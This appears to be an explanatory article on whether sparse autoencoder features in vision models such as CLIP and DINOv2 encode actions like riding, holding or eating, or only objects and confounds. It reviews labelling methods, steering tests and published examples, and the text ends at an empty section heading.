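# Do sparse autoencoder features in vision models represent actions, or only object categories?

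## What is a sparse autoencoder feature, and what would it mean for one to represent an action?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into parts, called features, that a person can inspect one at a time. In work on vision, the larger network is usually a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers (vectors) that other systems can use, for instance to classify the image or write a caption. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the images that activate it most. Many labels are names of things or their properties, such as parrot, sand or blue feathers. It is harder to settle whether any feature represents an action by a person or an animal, such as riding, partly because of what a feature is.

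### From an image to vectors

Most of the encoders in this research are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues adapted from language models in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network first cuts the image into a grid of square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned linear map turns each patch's 768 colour values into a patch vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position. The network also places another vector, called the class token, in front of the 196 patch vectors. The class token corresponds to no part of the picture and starts out identical for every image.

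All 197 vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smallest version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe. In each layer, a step called self-attention mixes information from every vector into every other. The class token gathers information from the whole image this way, and its final state is used to represent the image. The patch vectors change too. The vector for a patch on a horse's back starts out representing only a square of brown fur, but several layers later it may also carry information about the person sitting above it. This matters for actions because riding is a relation between two things and may not be visible in any single patch.

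The information in the vectors depends on how the encoder was trained. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs, making the image and text vectors of each true pair more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. Captions contain verbs, so training rewards an encoder for registering whatever distinguishes "a girl feeding a horse" from "a girl riding a horse", at least when both captions are in the same batch.

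Training on captions may help a model represent actions. CLIP beat a ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's object labels, by 14.5% and 7.7% on two datasets of actions in video. Radford and colleagues speculated that captions give wider supervision for verbs than noun labels do. But this comparison used the encoder's whole output rather than individual features, and a classifier can often guess the action from the objects in view.

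Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions, using two objectives. In the first, a student network and a teacher network receive different crops of the same image, and the student must match the teacher's output for the class token. In the second, the student receives an image with some patches masked and must match the teacher's output for those patches. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student. Oquab and colleagues argued that captions only approximate what an image contains, so training on text can lose visual detail. But neither objective provides any signal that a jockey and a cyclist are doing the same thing.

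Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, compared features from CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The closest DINOv2 feature they found also responded to Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most were of lamps. They concluded that language supervision teaches CLIP abstractions that images alone do not. This conclusion rests on a few features they found by hand, so it is only suggestive. Still, CLIP seems a better place than DINOv2 to look for a feature that represents riding in general.

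### From vectors to features

A single neuron, meaning one coordinate of the encoder's vector, often doesn't correspond to a single concept. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite the neuron contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, which showed that it was not responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP also has neurons that fire for unrelated objects, such as cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to store than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in the space of activity, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons, and these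 directions overlap.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It consists of two equations:

z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here x is one vector from the encoder, such as the 768 numbers for a patch. The autoencoder subtracts a learned offset b from x, multiplies the result by the matrix W_enc and adds a bias b_enc, which gives one score per feature. In the simplest version, σ sets negative scores to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The resulting list of activations, z, is much longer than x. Stevens and colleagues, for example, used 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers.

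The second equation maps the feature activations back to the encoder's space. Each column of W_dec is a direction in that space, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus the offset. Each feature therefore has a row of W_enc that determines when it fires and a column of W_dec that determines what it adds to the reconstruction.

Training aims at a good reconstruction from few active features. The standard way to get both is to minimise

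‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term measures the reconstruction error, the second adds up the activations, and λ sets how much each unit of activation costs. The penalty has a drawback, which is that it shrinks all activations, including those that ought to be large. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped it in favour of a rule called TopK: keep the k largest scores, set all the others to zero, and train on reconstruction error alone. When Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, applied TopK to vision encoders, they had 8,192 features and set k at 32, 64 or 128. Under this rule a feature competes with its neighbours. It can have a positive score for a picture and still register as zero because k other features scored higher, so a zero on a crowded photograph is weaker evidence of absence than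 it looks.

Some autoencoders take the class token as input and give one number per image for each feature. Others take patch vectors and give a map of where in the image the feature fires. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, reduce such a map to one number per image by taking its highest value. A map may be less useful for an action, which might not have a clear location, and *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that inspecting top-activating images works well only for features with a clear location.

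Neither the penalty nor the TopK rule depends on what a feature means. In every configuration that Chiaburu and colleagues tried, the autoencoder accounted for at least 89% of the variance in the encoder's vectors. But when they had a language model describe individual features and then predict activations from its descriptions, the average correlation with the real activations never exceeded 0.44. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee features that a person would recognise. An autoencoder will learn a feature for riding in general only if that helps it reconstruct vectors with few active units. If its training images show many people riding horses and hardly any riding elephants, a narrow feature for horse riding may work just as well, which is an example of what researchers call feature splitting.

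### Five readings of a "riding" feature

Suppose the images that most strongly activate a feature all show people on horses. At least five explanations of what the feature represents would fit those images, though "horse riding" is the natural label.

The feature may respond to horses, ridden or not (an object feature), to riding horses in particular (an object-specific action feature), or to riding anything (a general action feature). Or it may respond to a confound, something that merely accompanies riding in these photographs, such as legs astride a support or the turf and railings of a racecourse. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that a feature can correlate with a labelled concept across a whole dataset without encoding it, because of a background or something else that often appears with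 the concept.

The accounts differ on pictures such as a riderless horse in a field, a cyclist on a street, a person astride an elephant, and a person straddling a garden fence, none of them near a racecourse. More pictures of people on horses will not help much in choosing between the accounts.

| If the feature stands for | Riderless horse | Cyclist | Person on an elephant | Person straddling a fence |
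|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) horses | active | silent | silent | silent |
| (b) riding a horse | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| (c) riding anything | silent | active | active | silent |
| (d) a straddling posture | silent | active | active | active |
| (e) a racecourse | silent | silent | silent | silent |

The rows for riding a horse and for a racecourse are identical. If the feature does not activate on any of the four pictures, that rules out horses, riding in general and posture, but the feature could still represent either riding a horse or a racecourse. Distinguishing these takes two more pictures, one of someone riding a horse on a beach and one of a racecourse with nobody on it. The background must also be controlled throughout. If the riderless horse is in front of a grandstand, a racecourse feature will activate and look like a horse feature.

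Only the fence separates riding in general from posture, because a person can straddle a fence but isn't carried anywhere by it. It is unclear how much of that difference a still image can show, since a person sitting on a parked motorcycle looks a lot like a person riding one. For an encoder that takes single images, "riding" can hardly mean more than the visible arrangement of someone on top of the kind of thing that carries people, in a position to be carried. A passenger sitting sideways on the elephant would be a useful additional test, because that is riding without straddling.

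"Active" and "silent" are simplifications. A horse feature may respond faintly to an elephant, which is also a large four-legged animal, so its response should be compared with its usual activation on a mounted horse. A feature could also fit neither the first row nor the second, for example if it reaches half its usual level on a riderless horse and its full level on a mounted one.

### Responding to riding and being used for it

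The table covers what a feature responds to, which can be measured by giving the encoder an image and reading the activation. Saying that a feature "represents" riding often also suggests that the model uses the feature to produce its output. A feature could respond to every ridden animal in a dataset even if none of the model's later computation depended on it.

To test whether a model uses a feature, researchers set the feature's activation by hand and observe what changes, which is called steering. Stevens and colleagues compute the activations z for a vector x and set aside the error x − x̂, the part the autoencoder failed to rebuild. They then alter one activation, decode, add the error back and run the rest of the model on the result. Because the error is unchanged, any difference in the output comes from the altered feature. When they suppressed a "blue feathers" feature in a photograph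 of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. When they suppressed a "sand" feature in DINOv2, a segmentation model relabelled the sandy patches as ground or water and changed little else. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes how setting one feature in CLIP's encoder altered the text answers of LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's vectors as input.

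Many features have no such clear effect. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) steered 12,000 features from one layer of CLIP and measured how far each shifted the model's probabilities over a vocabulary of concept names. By their threshold, 1,322 features (about 11%) were steerable. The others may still affect the model. As Joseph and colleagues note, a feature may take effect only together with others, or the vocabulary may lack a word for what it does. The second explanation is a real possibility for actions if the vocabulary consists mostly of nouns.

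The features that respond to a concept may even tend to be different from the ones the model uses to produce its output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features in two language models on how well the words that activate a feature match the words its direction points to, and on how much amplifying the feature promotes those words in the output. Few features scored high on both. One that fired reliably on the word "primary" had almost no effect on the text until they amplified it very strongly, and then the model repeated "school" over and over. The same may not hold for vision encoders, but the result is a reason not to conclude that a model uses a feature just because the images that activate it most all show the same thing.

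To test whether CLIP uses a feature to represent riding, one could suppress the feature on a photograph of a person on a horse, then compare how well CLIP matches the picture to "a person riding a horse" and to "a person standing next to a horse". Suppressing a riding feature should weaken the first match relative to the second, whereas suppressing a horse feature should weaken both. Finding that amplifying the feature makes the word "riding" more likely would be much weaker evidence, because captions that mention horses often mention riding too, so a plain horse feature could have the same effect. The suppression test also needs repeating on the cyclist and the elephant, since a feature for riding horses and a feature for riding anything would give the same result on the first photograph.

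## How do researchers name a feature from its top images?

An autoencoder can have thousands of features, and researchers label most of them the same way. They run a set of images through the model, record how strongly each feature responds, and pick the few images with the strongest response for each feature. They then mark where the feature is active in those images and ask a person or a language model what the marked regions share. Several common choices in this process make it less likely that a feature for riding would get the label "riding".

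Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, automated the whole routine for LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a newer version of LLaVA. Their autoencoder takes its input from the 25th layer of the language model, which processes image and text together, so its features come from the language model, not the vision encoder. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, of which at most 256 are active for any one input vector.

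### Choosing and ranking the images

Zhang and colleagues used 46,684 images, some from LLaVA's training data and the rest from other datasets. Other groups used narrower collections. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, used ImageNet, and Chiaburu and colleagues used bird photographs and two other sets in which each picture mostly shows one object. The range of images matters for actions because researchers can tell a feature for riding in general from one for riding horses only if the dataset contains other mounts. Ferrando and colleagues found that descriptions improved as they added images, but only slowly beyond about 15,000. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their collection was too small and may have led them to count some working features as inactive.

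An autoencoder that reads patches gives many activations per image, and ranking the images requires a single number. If z_p is the feature's activation on patch p and there are N patches, the two common choices are

mean: (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_N) / N

maximum: the largest of z_1, …, z_N

Zhang and colleagues averaged a feature's activation over 576 patches, and Ferrando and colleagues describe averaging as the typical choice. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, also ranked images by the mean. To summarise what a single image contains, they instead counted the patches on which a feature exceeds a small threshold. Both measures favour things that take up much of the image. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* (2022), an earlier paper on grouping images by their activations, also notes that the mean rises when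 a feature appears in many places.

Suppose a riding feature has an activation of 10 on the six patches where a distant rider's legs meet the horse, and zero elsewhere. In a second photograph, of a crowded racecourse, it reaches only 2, but on 60 patches. The mean activations across all patches are about 0.10 and 0.21, so the racecourse ranks higher by the mean, while the distant rider ranks higher by the maximum. An action visible only in the small area where two things touch therefore ranks low by the mean unless the photograph is a close-up or shows the action many times. Ranking by the maximum avoids this problem, but a single stray patch can lift an irrelevant image to the top.

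It is unclear how often the choice changes a feature's name. *CFM* (2026), which trains classifiers on autoencoder features, combines the mean and the maximum. Using the maximum alone gave the same accuracy on ImageNet and lowered accuracy by 0.4% on Places365. But these datasets label objects and places rather than actions, and a classifier's accuracy depends on all the images, whereas a feature's name depends on only the top few.

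Zhang and colleagues kept the top five images for each feature, as did Ferrando and colleagues. Chiaburu and colleagues kept ten, using five to produce a description and the other five to check it. Five images out of 46,684 is about one in 9,000. A riding feature that responds slightly more to horses than to bicycles could easily have only horses in its top five images.

### Marking the active patches

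The explainer (the person or model that supplies the name) also needs to know which part of each image matters. Zhang and colleagues left the most active patches visible and painted the rest black. This is sensible for a feature that detects parrots, because it removes the branch and the sky, but for riding it can remove half of the action. The explainer then sees only a seated person if the feature is most active on the rider, or only a horse's back if it is most active on the animal. "Riding" is a natural answer only when enough of both the rider and the animal is visible.

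The visible patches may not be the ones that made the feature fire. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* traces activations in CLIP back to the parts of the image that produced them. One feature, which its authors named "despair", was most active on a patch of background floor, but a frowning face and spilled pills together caused it to fire. They checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand, and in layer 22 about 14% were active somewhere other than the evidence that drove them. These tended to be abstract or composite concepts, such as "knight in armour" and "three". The count is subjective, but riding is also a composite concept, so a riding feature could behave the same way, and a black mask would then hide the patches it depends on.

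Active regions can also be marked more gently. Lim and colleagues multiply each patch by its activation, so that weakly active regions fade gradually. Ferrando and colleagues compared black masks with heatmaps, which are coloured layers over the whole image that show where the feature is active. They also named features a second way, by steering each one on a blank white image and asking the model to describe the image. They then examined the 300 features for which the descriptions from steering and from top images differed most in how well they fitted the active regions. Many of these seemed to be background features, for branches or foliage. For InternVL3, descriptions from top images named an animal in 41.7% of cases with heatmaps, against 6.3% with masks. Apparently, the explainer tends to name the most conspicuous thing in the picture when all of it is visible.

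Masks were not better on every test, though. Ferrando and colleagues also generated new images from each description and measured how often these images activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For the model Gemma 3, they did so 79% of the time with heatmaps and 72% with masks. InternVL3 showed almost no difference. For a riding feature, a mask may hide the rider, and a heatmap may lead the explainer to say "horse" because the horse is large.

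Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, tested the evidence more directly. They gave a language model the marked images for a feature, then two new, similar images, and asked which would activate the feature more. Guessing would give 50%. On bird photographs, the model was right 70.6% of the time when a coloured overlay marked the active region and 67.0% when an outline did.

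Adding images with low activation made a larger difference. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 73.0% on bird photographs encoded with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, but only from 74.7% to 76.9% on ImageNet. This may be because a low-activation image from a bird dataset still shows a bird, so the contrast isolates a detail, whereas one from ImageNet could show something unrelated, such as a teapot. If so, the useful images to add to five pictures of mounted horses are pictures of riderless horses, which a random choice of low-activation images will rarely include.

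### Asking for a name

Some researchers use people for the last step. In *Line of Sight* (2025), expert raters viewed the images that activate randomly chosen features in LLaVA-NeXT. That works for a sample, but labeling 131,072 features by hand is impractical, so Zhang and colleagues gave the masked images to a larger model, LLaVA-OneVision with 72 billion parameters. The model could also answer that it found no common pattern.

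The wording of the prompt affects whether the explainer model can name a feature as an action. The prompt that Zhang and colleagues used asks for a short description of the highlighted regions without interpretation. It allows actions, since its sample answers include "actions related to joy or happiness" as well as "mesh-like structures". Ferrando and colleagues told their explainer to begin with "The highlighted element in the image is a", which calls for a noun. A model can complete that sentence with "person riding a horse", but "riding" alone hardly fits.

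The method of Chiaburu and colleagues makes it even harder to name a feature after an action. They cut each image into a grid of sixteen tiles and had one model describe only the textures, shapes and colours in each tile. A second model then inferred the concept from these captions and the activation scores, without seeing the image. A tile showing a stirrup and part of a boot would be described as dark leather and curved metal. Chiaburu and colleagues note that captioning loses visual information and that most of the resulting terms were generic.

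They also compared the method with people in a survey of 16 participants, using two features. The model and most participants named one feature "branches" and the other "water". The model was better at predicting where the features would be active in further images. Its predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.66 and 0.88, while the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. A language model therefore seems an adequate substitute for a person on concepts like these, but the survey covered only two features, and neither concept is an action.

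### Scoring the names

To check their descriptions, Zhang and colleagues had a small language model shorten each one, for example from a sentence about train tracks to "Train tracks". Grounding DINO, a program that finds things matching a phrase, then located the train tracks in the image, and a segmentation model called SAM traced their outline. The score is the area shared by the outlined region and the feature's active region, divided by the total area the two cover, so a perfect match scores 1.

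Over a subset of 5,000 features, the average overlap was 0.20 on the top five images and 0.005 on five random images. Random images are a weak baseline because most features are inactive on most images, so a random image will usually score close to zero however good or bad the label is. In a separate check on 100 features, using smaller autoencoders at layers 8, 25 and 32, the averages were 0.30, 0.31 and 0.40.

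Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o and two human experts whether descriptions matched the highlighted regions. GPT-4o accepted 89% of 600 descriptions, spread evenly over six categories from scene to colour. The experts checked 60 descriptions each and accepted 75%. The lower human figure suggests that GPT-4o is somewhat generous, though 60 descriptions is a small sample.

The overlap score suits objects much better than actions. "Riding" has no outline of its own, so a segmentation model has to outline the rider, the horse, or both. The shortening step makes this worse because it uses a prompt to extract "the key entities" from each description, which could well reduce "people riding horses" to "horses".

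A true riding feature might be active on 40 patches around the saddle, 25 on the horse and 15 on the rider. If the outline of the horse covers 150 patches, the overlap is 25 / (150 + 40 − 25), or about 0.15. A horse feature active on 120 of the same 150 patches would score 0.80. The riding feature would look worse even though it correctly represents riding. Zhang and colleagues show a similar case in a real feature for written words, which scores only 0.10 although they consider its description accurate.

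The accept-or-reject judgement doesn't need an outline, but it is too coarse to separate actions from objects. If the highlighted region shows a person on a horse, "horses", "riders" and "horse riding" all match it. Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to measure the similarity between each description and its images, which averaged 23.6, against 18.2 for random images. That measure can in principle register a verb, but it may not be sensitive enough. When Gu and colleagues varied the evidence behind their descriptions, the CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 (on this scale, Zhang's averages would be 0.236 and 0.182) and the overlap score moved only between 0.232 and 0.248, even though some of that evidence had improved predictions of the feature's activation by several percentage points.

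Ferrando and colleagues generated images from the description, which also avoids the outline problem. But an image generated from "a person riding a horse" contains a horse, so a feature that responds to any horse would pass the test with that label.

### Giving the explainer more context

Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, argue that black masks remove too much context and make the descriptions less accurate. They kept the black masks, the top five images and a 72-billion-parameter explainer, and looked at the first 5,000 features of an autoencoder with the same design. But they also showed the explainer the question and answer that come with each image in their dataset.

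Lanza and colleagues tested whether each description could be matched to its own feature's top images. CLIP compared those images with all the descriptions, and a description counted as correct if it ranked among the best n. They blurred the inactive patches for this step because black ones made CLIP unreliable. With n = 1, the share of correct descriptions rose from 0.15 under Zhang and colleagues' procedure to 0.45 under Lanza and colleagues' procedure. With n = 5, it rose from 0.31 to 0.79. Averaged over n from 1 to 5, it rose from 0.246 to 0.658, and a second model, ALIGN, gave nearly the same result, 0.220 to 0.670.

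The new procedure produced far fewer visual concepts, 470 against 1,391. Multiplying these counts by the average rates gives about 310 correct descriptions for the new procedure and about 340 for the old one. If the rate also covers the 132 features that Lanza and colleagues classed as multimodal, because their visual and textual descriptions nearly agreed, the new figure is about 400. In either case, much of the improvement seems to come from having fewer bad descriptions rather than many more good ones. The smaller number may also make the test easier, if each description is compared only with others from the same procedure. On the older measure, which compares images with broad category names, the two procedures were almost level, at 21.98 and 20.84 with CLIP.

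The added text could help or mislead the explainer about actions. The answers in this dataset contain many verbs, and the examples that Lanza and colleagues print mention paddling a kayak and whisking eggs. Such text can help the explainer identify riding when the image shows only a horse's back. But if a feature responds to horses whether or not anyone is riding them, and its five top images happen to come with questions about riders, the explainer may call it "horse riding", even though it is prompted to rely mainly on the image. Rerunning the explainer on the same images with the verbs deleted from the text would show how often this happens.

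## Which features reported in image models look like actions?

Researchers have labelled a few image-model features with words such as "eating", "being held" and "sitting". Most of these labels are based on a handful of pictures, and the features could usually be responding to an object, a posture or a confound instead. None of the researchers reports a still-image feature that responds to riding on several different mounts, and there seems to be no published example elsewhere.

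### Activities tied to one kind of object

Some feature labels name an activity, such as tennis, that rarely appears without its own equipment. In 2024 a researcher trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on the class token of a large CLIP model, using ImageNet photographs, and published the images that most activated some of the more interesting features. One was a tennis feature, and images generated to activate it contained rackets, balls and wristbands. The feature may well respond to tennis, but it could instead respond to the equipment, which can also appear in a photograph where nobody is playing.

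Feature 3 in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* is labelled "canoes and kayaks on water", which names objects. When Zhang and colleagues held this feature at a high value and asked LLaVA for a story about Alice and Bob, the two went paddling on calm water. Without the change, the story began in a cosy living room. A feature labelled as an object can thus lead the model to describe an action, so an action in the output is poor evidence that the feature represents one.

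Pictures of an empty court or a kayak on a roof rack would show whether these features activate only when a player or paddler is present. Even if they did, they would be object-specific action features at most, because the activity does not carry over to other objects. Someone who hits a shuttlecock over a net is playing badminton, not tennis. Riding, holding and eating can each involve many objects. A person can hold a cup, a baby or an umbrella, for example, so researchers can test whether a feature responds to the holding or to the thing held. "Playing" is a harder case, since playing the violin, playing chess and playing football have little visible in common. A feature that covered all three would probably reflect captions more than anything visible.

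Other labels tie a behaviour to one kind of animal. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) presents a feature for a dog with its tongue out as a "behavioral trait", but one of its figure captions calls the concept "dog tongue", which is a body part. Both descriptions fit equally well because the examples show only dogs. Testing the feature on an image of a panting cat would be more informative than testing it on another dog.

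A feature for an activity can turn into a feature for one person during training. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose output vectors are sparse, so its features need no separate autoencoder. They compared the model at five points in training. One feature responded first to a mixture of sports pictures, then to football, and finally to Lionel Messi in both pictures and text. A likely reason is that captions of football photographs often name the player, so recognising Messi helps more than recognising football when matching a picture to its caption. Qin and colleagues leave open whether such changes reflect knowledge or noise.

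### Eating and being held

The 2024 autoencoder for CLIP's class token also had a feature labelled "animals eating other animals". This is a better candidate than tennis, because the label covers more than one kind of predator and prey. But the label gives no reason to think that the feature would respond to a cow grazing or a child eating a sandwich, as a feature for eating in general should. The feature might also respond to anything held in a mouth, since a heron carrying a fish to its nest looks much like a heron eating one. The autoencoder takes only the class token as input, so it can't produce a map of where in the image the feature responds, which would help show whether the mouth matters.

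Another feature in the same collection, "mum and babies", is named for a family relationship, not an action. It could just be detecting a large animal close to a small one of the same species.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that affects all these examples. Autoencoders trained on the same data with the same settings, but from different random starting points, can learn substantially different features. The paper proposes replacing the autoencoder's encoder with a separate search for the best activations for each input. Compared with the average of six existing designs, this method improved agreement between runs by 17.6% for feature directions and 35.9% for activations. We do not know whether "animals eating other animals" would appear again if someone repeated the 2024 training run. If it did not, the feature would tell us less about CLIP.

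The feature labelled "being held" comes from another project, published in June 2024. Its autoencoder took as input the vectors that a larger CLIP-style encoder produced for 1.4 million ImageNet images. It had 163,840 features, of which about 58,000 were ever active. To see what a feature did, the researchers started with the vector for a fixed template image and set the feature to 7.5 times the highest activation in the dataset. They then added back the reconstruction error and used the image generator Kandinsky 2.2 to make a picture from the result. For the "being held" feature, the picture showed the subject being held.

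This is more informative than top-activating images because it shows what the feature adds to a picture that nobody chose for its content. But it doesn't show whether the feature represents holding or only hands. Even if the feature represented only hands, the generator could have added the grip from its own training, since in most photographs a hand next to a small object is holding it. The feature was also set very high, which is another reason for caution. Qin and colleagues later found that this autoencoder activates more than 10,000 features for a single image, so each one may contribute very little at its normal level.

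In the same project, a human reviewer judged that 88% of 200 randomly chosen generated pictures clearly showed the intended change. Gemini wrote automatic labels from the top images and the generated picture, and the reviewer rated 63% of 200 labels as good or great. The features ranged from dog breeds to times of day, so these figures don't measure how often a label that names an action is right. Such labels are probably harder to get right than "American robin", another of the project's examples.

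Qin and colleagues compared the same autoencoder with their own model, Sparse CLIP, on Clarity, the average similarity between the CLIP vectors of the images that activate a feature. On ImageNet, the autoencoder scored 0.521, compared with 0.485 for the dataset as a whole and 0.559 for the best version of Sparse CLIP. On a more varied set of web images, the scores were 0.450, 0.422 and 0.557, respectively. By this measure, the images that activate one of the autoencoder's features are only a little more alike than an arbitrary selection of images.

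However, Clarity may be biased against actions. A feature for holding would activate on images of babies, cups and umbrellas. The vectors for these images are less alike than those for a hundred umbrellas, so the feature would probably score lower than an umbrella feature even if it responded to holding perfectly. Other measures don't give a clear answer either. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several standard measures of how interpretable an autoencoder's features are, and found that they did not correlate with one another or with the accuracy of activations predicted from written descriptions.

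Gu and colleagues have since developed a more controlled way to turn a change in a feature back into a picture. They start with a real photograph and multiply the feature's existing activation by a chosen factor. If z is the activation on a patch, w the feature's direction and γ the factor, the patch vector h becomes

h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

so γ = 1 leaves the patch unchanged and γ = 0 removes the feature. They change only the patches that matter most, choosing the smallest set that accounts for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four. A decoder trained to reconstruct images from patch vectors then draws the result. Gu and colleagues prefer this to a diffusion model like Kandinsky, whose step-by-step generation adds uncertainty about whether the picture reflects the feature.

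To test a possible feature for being held, one could take a photograph of a hand holding a cup and set γ to zero. If the hand disappeared, the feature would look like a hand feature. If the hand stayed but let go of the cup, holding would be a more plausible reading. Gu and colleagues did not run this kind of test, because they worked with birds, cars and ImageNet categories. Their reconstructions also did not always help in predicting which of two images would activate a DINOv3 feature more. Adding them to the top images raised accuracy from 66.3% to 68.2% on bird photographs but lowered it from 74.7% to 71.4% on ImageNet.

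### Eating and sitting in a model that answers questions

Feature 14 in Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder is labeled "people eat foods", the plainest description of an action in any of this work. However, the feature belongs to the language part of LLaVA-NeXT-8B, so it is not evidence about what the vision encoder represents. It also responded to the word "hungry" printed in an image that showed nobody eating. When Zhang and colleagues asked the model for a story about Alice and Bob, without giving it an image, the story opened like a fairy tale about two best friends. When they set the feature's activation to 50, the model instead wrote about a greedy man who would do anything for money.

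Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model can reason from eating to the broader ideas of hunger and greed. But the feature may represent appetite, which would most often appear in photographs as people eating. Under either interpretation, the feature covers more than the action in its label. It is also a single striking example. When Zhang and colleagues steered 100 object features and asked the model to describe a plain white image, the answer changed for only 11.

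Features for emotions and other states raise the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe a "happy" feature that covers both joy and acts of celebration. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) alters features for emotion, physiological state and level of threat on the patches that cover the person or animal. Vision features evidently aren't limited to object categories, then. But a threat can come from an aggressive dog or an unstable cliff, and a feature that covers both does not represent an action.

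*VisualScratchpad* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the vision encoder. The researchers trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on several layers of a large CLIP encoder, then used them to study mistakes by LLaVA-NeXT-8B. One photograph showed an elderly person standing with a walking frame. Asked whether the person was sitting or standing, the model answered "sitting". Features that the researchers had labelled "sitting" and "(wheel)chair" were active, and setting these features to zero changed the answer to "standing".

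The "sitting" feature was therefore active on someone who was not sitting. The question can't have caused this, because the encoder processes the image before the language model combines it with the text. Perhaps the feature responds to a metal frame beside an elderly person, which is common in pictures of wheelchair users, and is labeled "sitting" because the person usually is. The experiment also shows that such a feature can affect the model's answer. But Lim and colleagues removed the features as a group, over two rounds, so the contribution of "sitting" alone is unclear. They also chose the photograph from a dataset designed to expose errors, so the feature may be more reliable on ordinary pictures.

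In another example from Lim and colleagues, LLaVA described a cup in a gloved hand as being on a surface. The encoder feature they point to is for knitted gloves, an object, and they mention none for holding. LLaVA answered correctly once the question referred to "a hand with a mitten". They suggest that the model had not connected the gloves it detected with the word "hand". A holding feature would have helped here, but one example can't show that the encoder lacks one.

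In a figure caption, *VisualScratchpad* also makes a more general claim that may cover actions: early layers capture position and colour, middle layers capture the shapes of objects, and late layers understand "scene-level events". But the text names no such event, and elsewhere it uses the vaguer phrase "scene-level semantics", which could equally describe a kitchen or a beach. The case studies use layer 18 of 24, which the researchers chose because its features correspond well to objects.

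### Crashes

In CLIP, Stevens and colleagues found the closest thing to a feature that represents an event across different objects. It responded to photographs of car accidents, to crashed planes and to cartoons of crashes, and they concluded that CLIP had learned an abstract representation of "accident". The most similar DINOv2 feature did not respond reliably to the same pictures, and the ImageNet images that activated it most were not of crashes. DINOv2 seemed instead to have several features for visual details of accidents, such as crumpled metal.

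The CLIP feature may be similar. Stevens and colleagues note in a caption that it also fires on "generally damaged metal". Most photographs of car and plane crashes show damaged metal, and cartoons of crashes usually do too, so damaged metal alone could explain every example. Testing the feature on images of a dented tin in a recycling bin and a cyclist falling onto grass would show whether it responds to damaged metal or to accidents. Even if it doesn't depend on metal, it might represent the result of a crash rather than the event, since most pictures of accidents also show the aftermath.

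The five readings of a riding feature have counterparts for each of these labels.

| Label | Object | Action with one kind of object | Action across objects | Posture or arrangement | Confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals eating other animals | predators | predators eating prey | eating anything | something in an open mouth | blood or a carcass |
| Being held | hands | holding small objects | holding anything | a hand next to an object | close-up photography |
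| People eat foods | food | people eating meals | eating by any animal | a hand near the mouth | hunger or appetite |
| Sitting | chairs | sitting in a wheelchair | sitting on anything | bent knees | old age or walking aids |
| Crashes | wrecked vehicles | vehicles colliding | anything colliding | objects at odd angles | damaged metal |

The published examples rule out very few of these readings. The walking-frame photograph is evidence that the "sitting" feature doesn't need a seated person, and the word "hungry" is evidence that feature 14 doesn't need someone to be eating. For the other three labels, nobody has published the feature's response to a picture that shows the action's usual objects without the action.

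### Looking for a riding feature

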